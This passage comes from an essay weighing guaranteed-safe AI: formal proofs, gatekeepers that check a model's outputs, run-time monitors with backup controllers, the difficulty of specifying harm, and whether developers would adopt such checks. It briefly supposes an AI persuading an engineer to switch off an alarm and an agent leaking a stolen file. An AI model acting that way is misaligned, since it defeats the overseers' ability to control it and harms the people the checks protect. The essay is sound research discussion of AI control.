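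Ammann applies the idea to viruses. She would pair each protein that a virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus into a cell, instead of simulating a body. If no pair could, she would conclude that the virus can't infect anyone. The check is cautious enough to reject some useful gene therapies, but it might still miss dangerous viruses. Herpes simplex needs several of its surface proteins, acting together, to enter a cell, so a check of one pair at a time might clear all of them. Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into human DNA, which don't need a virus to carry them.

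Omohundro's answer is better because the proof doesn't have to cover biology. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would make only those. Engineers would then have to prove only that the synthesiser checks each order against the list and that nobody can tamper with it. The board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, and a researcher who needed a new one would have to wait for approval.

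Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find models that are both sound and narrow enough to prove something useful, and called the claim "risible". The battery controller from the opening section, whose backup copes with disturbances of up to 0.5, illustrates the difficulty. If the model has to include everything customers could do, the disturbance might reach 0.6. At the edge of the safe range, where x is 0.5, the backup pushes back with a force of only 0.5, so a disturbance of 0.6 would push x out of the range, and no certificate for this backup exists. If the modeller leaves out the unlikely cases, the proof succeeds but may not hold for the actual grid.

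Ammann therefore restricts the approach to domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, where the outcome doesn't depend on what particular people do. Electricity demand often qualifies. Suppose each of a million homes has a one-in-ten chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle, independently of the others. Total demand then averages 200 megawatts, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 megawatts. Kettle use stops being independent when many viewers put the kettle on at half-time in a televised football match, but grid operators can include the match in the model. They can't model in the same way whether an AI would persuade a particular engineer to switch off an alarm.

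One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The containment design avoids this problem only if nobody reads the AI's free-form output, which excludes most of what people use frontier models for.

Run-time monitoring is the other common reply. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was hard to model, so the researchers approximated it with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. If the real ball began to behave differently from the simulated one, a monitor could detect this and switch to a backup. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, because the proof of safety assumes that the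 model is right, and the monitor checks that assumption.

Monitoring works only if an error shows up before it causes harm and a backup can still prevent that harm. Both conditions are realistic for batteries, aircraft and table tennis. But once an agent on the open internet has published a stolen file, no backup controller can restore a safe state.

Neither side has won this argument since 2024. The new proofs concern software, where Dickson had already accepted that formal verification works, and nothing comparable has appeared for biology or human behaviour. His objection still holds for an AI that deals with people on an open network, but it is much weaker for a controller with a few measurable inputs and a reliable backup.

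### Who can write down "harm"?

Even with a good world model, a gatekeeper needs a definition of what to prevent. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not misinform. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and the developer can't know in advance who will see it or where.

Ammann replies that engineers can list forbidden states without defining harm in general. For the grid, they can require the frequency to stay within its limits and define good performance in a separate specification. People can also read and dispute a written specification more easily than the written principles that some companies use to train chatbots, because nobody knows exactly how a principle affects the model's behaviour.

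This works for a frequency limit, but Dalrymple's limit on harm that wouldn't have happened without the AI is more difficult. Suppose a hospital has a 0.1 probability of losing power on a stormy night, whether the old controller or the AI is running. If both would fail on the same nights, the AI never causes a new blackout. If they would fail on different nights, all of the AI's blackouts are new, and the probability of new harm is 0.1. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody can run the same night twice. A cautious gatekeeper therefore has to assume 0.1. With a limit of 0.05, it would reject the AI even though blackouts would be no more frequent than under the old controller. To avoid this, it would need a causal model detailed enough to show which storms would make each controller fail.

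Specifications have become a bigger part of the problem as proofs have become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 describe some of the company's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the software is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

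The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, but nobody needs to read them because Lean checks them. People still have to trust the 26,000 or so lines of specifications and definitions of how the chip behaves that the proofs rest on, because an error there could make the guarantee worthless. That is only about one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but far more than the few hundred lines Dalrymple and colleagues estimated for a proof checker alone.

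In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved and the assumptions they have made. When someone spent years verifying a kernel or a compiler, other experts examined the work closely, and the researcher's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile. Keles notes that the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler still had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "verified" software by a thousand, far more than experts can examine. He also thinks that the parts of a program closest to its users, such as the layout of a screen, have no mathematical definition of correctness.

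ARIA accepts much of this. In its 2026 thesis, it expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and it recommends a paper by the computer scientist S. K. Lahiri (2026) whose title calls formalising intent "a grand challenge". ARIA's planned interfaces would show people counterexamples, which can expose a rule that allows too much if somebody recognises the result as bad. Counterexamples help less when people disagree about what counts as harm, or when nobody thought to include the harm in the model.

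The events of 2026 have strengthened the specification objection. When a team of experts needed years to prove one specification, few people worried about who would check a thousand.

### The size of the networks

In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. That is ten thousand times the 100 million parameters that ARIA, in its 2024 call, had wanted the new language to handle. The networks that Giacobbe and colleagues used as certificates for chips had 13 hidden neurons.

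Size makes it harder to prove things about a network. One simple method starts with a range for each input and calculates ranges layer by layer. Suppose a layer turns the numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next layer outputs half the sum and half the difference of those two results. Together the layers return a and b unchanged. But if a and b lie between −1 and 1, the first layer gives two ranges from −2 to 2, and the second layer gives −2 to 2 again, because the method does not track how the two results are related. Each further pair of layers doubles the width of the calculated ranges. After 100 layers, they are about 10¹⁵ times too wide.

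Better methods keep track of how the numbers are related and would get this example right. They need more computation, and they lose some precision wherever a network does something other than add and multiply by constants. An exact method can consider every combination of neurons that are on or off. Three hundred neurons have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can skip most of them, but not enough to handle a frontier model.

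The gatekeeper design avoids the problem of scale because the checker examines the model's output, not the model. Omohundro gave the size of transformers as a reason for using a gatekeeper. A larger model's proofs are no harder to check, and the model will probably be better at finding them. Scale is therefore a close to decisive objection to proving a frontier model itself safe, but it hardly matters for checking software the model writes. Controllers fall in between because their certificates need not grow with the model that helped find them, but must hold for every state of the physical system, and the published examples with randomness have few variables.

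### Whether anyone needs the new languages

The library proofs used Rocq and the Signal proofs used Lean, both of which existed long before ARIA's programme. If general-purpose models can already verify important software with these tools, one can fairly ask what the category theorists add. Hatfield-Dodds raised a broader version of this doubt in early 2025, when he called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader of Ammann's post thought this unfair, because the position paper was less than a year old and ARIA had only just begun to fund the projects that would test it. That defence was reasonable then, but it is weaker now that the programme has about a year left.

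The new results also cast some doubt on ARIA's view that AI agents need a new proof database. Keles reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the library project. This was a favourable case, though, because the work divided into 239 programs that agents could handle separately. Proofs about one large connected system might be much harder with the same tools.

ARIA's reply distinguishes scale from scope. Scale is how large and how close to real use a verified system is, while scope is the kinds of system that people can model at all. AI has increased the scale of verification dramatically. The library proofs did much less for its scope, as a comparison with a national grid makes clear:

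| | Anthropic and Theorem's library proofs | A certified controller for a national grid |
|---|---|---|
| State | Bits in memory and on the chip | Also voltages, frequencies and temperatures |
| Change over time | One instruction after another | Continuous, with sudden switches |
| Uncertainty | Any input under 64 MB | Probabilities, and ranges where nobody knows the odds |
| Activity | A single thread | Thousands of devices acting at once |
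| Surroundings | A modelled chip and operating system | Weather, customers and repair crews |

The programme's theory is mostly about the right-hand column, and none of the 2026 software results shows that its ideas are unnecessary.

But they also don't show that the ideas need a new language. Mathematicians can define differential equations, probability distributions and even double categories in Lean. Chaudhuri and colleagues include what cryptographers call computational proofs, which normally bound an attacker's probability of success, so Lean can already handle some probabilistic guarantees about real code. An AI could in principle write the mathematics of a grid in Lean from scratch. The work would be long and repetitive, but that probably wouldn't stop an AI that writes a billion lines of proof.

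The best remaining argument for the categorical approach is probably that people have to read the world model and the specification, even though nobody has to read a proof once a checker has accepted it. A grid engineer can follow a Petri net or a wiring diagram far more easily than thousands of lines of Lean. If the diagram is itself a precise mathematical object, the engineer is also reading the same model that the proof checker uses. A theory of composition would also let people examine a system one part at a time.

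This argument needs testing. Two teams could each use the same frontier AI model to certify a controller for a real microgrid, one with ordinary proof assistants and the other with the programme's languages. They could then compare how many mistakes the grid's own engineers caught in each team's model of the grid. Until someone runs a test like this, the necessity objection looks strong for software and unsettled for physical systems.

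### Whether developers would use a gatekeeper

Even a perfect gatekeeper protects nobody if developers release their models without one. Hatfield-Dodds thought verified tools would be an uncompetitive substitute for generally capable AI. A developer who accepts only proved outputs gives up every task for which no proof exists, while rivals can still sell AI that does those tasks. One of Ammann's readers asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain. That fraction matters because Dalrymple's game required restricted AI to earn over 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI while the research lasted.

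Ammann argued in 2025 that although each application might be narrow, the same workflow could produce many of them, in power grids, supply chains and research laboratories. Ammann also argued that proofs could help rivals cooperate. For example, two countries might agree to limit the computing power used to train a model, and each could then prove that it had kept to the limit. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let them do this without exposing trade secrets.

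Dickson also objects that a proof about a machine is useful only to someone who knows that it describes the machine they are using. For physical equipment, checking this takes inspections, which AI companies may refuse. The user of an online chatbot can't tell what is running on the server. Proofs about compiled code partly address the objection, because anyone who downloads a program can compare it, byte for byte, with the one in the proof, but this doesn't help with a remote service. ARIA now lists the problem among its open challenges and suggests secure hardware and zero-knowledge methods as starting points.

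ARIA largely conceded the wider point when it shifted its focus from gatekeepers to making society harder to damage. Omohundro was already moving in this direction in early 2025. He had hoped that dangerous AI would need trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. After DeepSeek's R1 and Microsoft's small mathematical models, he suspected that a model on a phone might be powerful enough to cause harm. He concluded that the world needs infrastructure that even a powerful AI can't subvert, and that only proofs can provide it.

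Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but says that pursuing it isn't really an AI safety agenda. Another reader disagreed, because the leading AI companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, and a developer's precautions achieve little if a thief can use the model without them. Verified software could make such theft harder, but it wouldn't limit what the developer does with the model.
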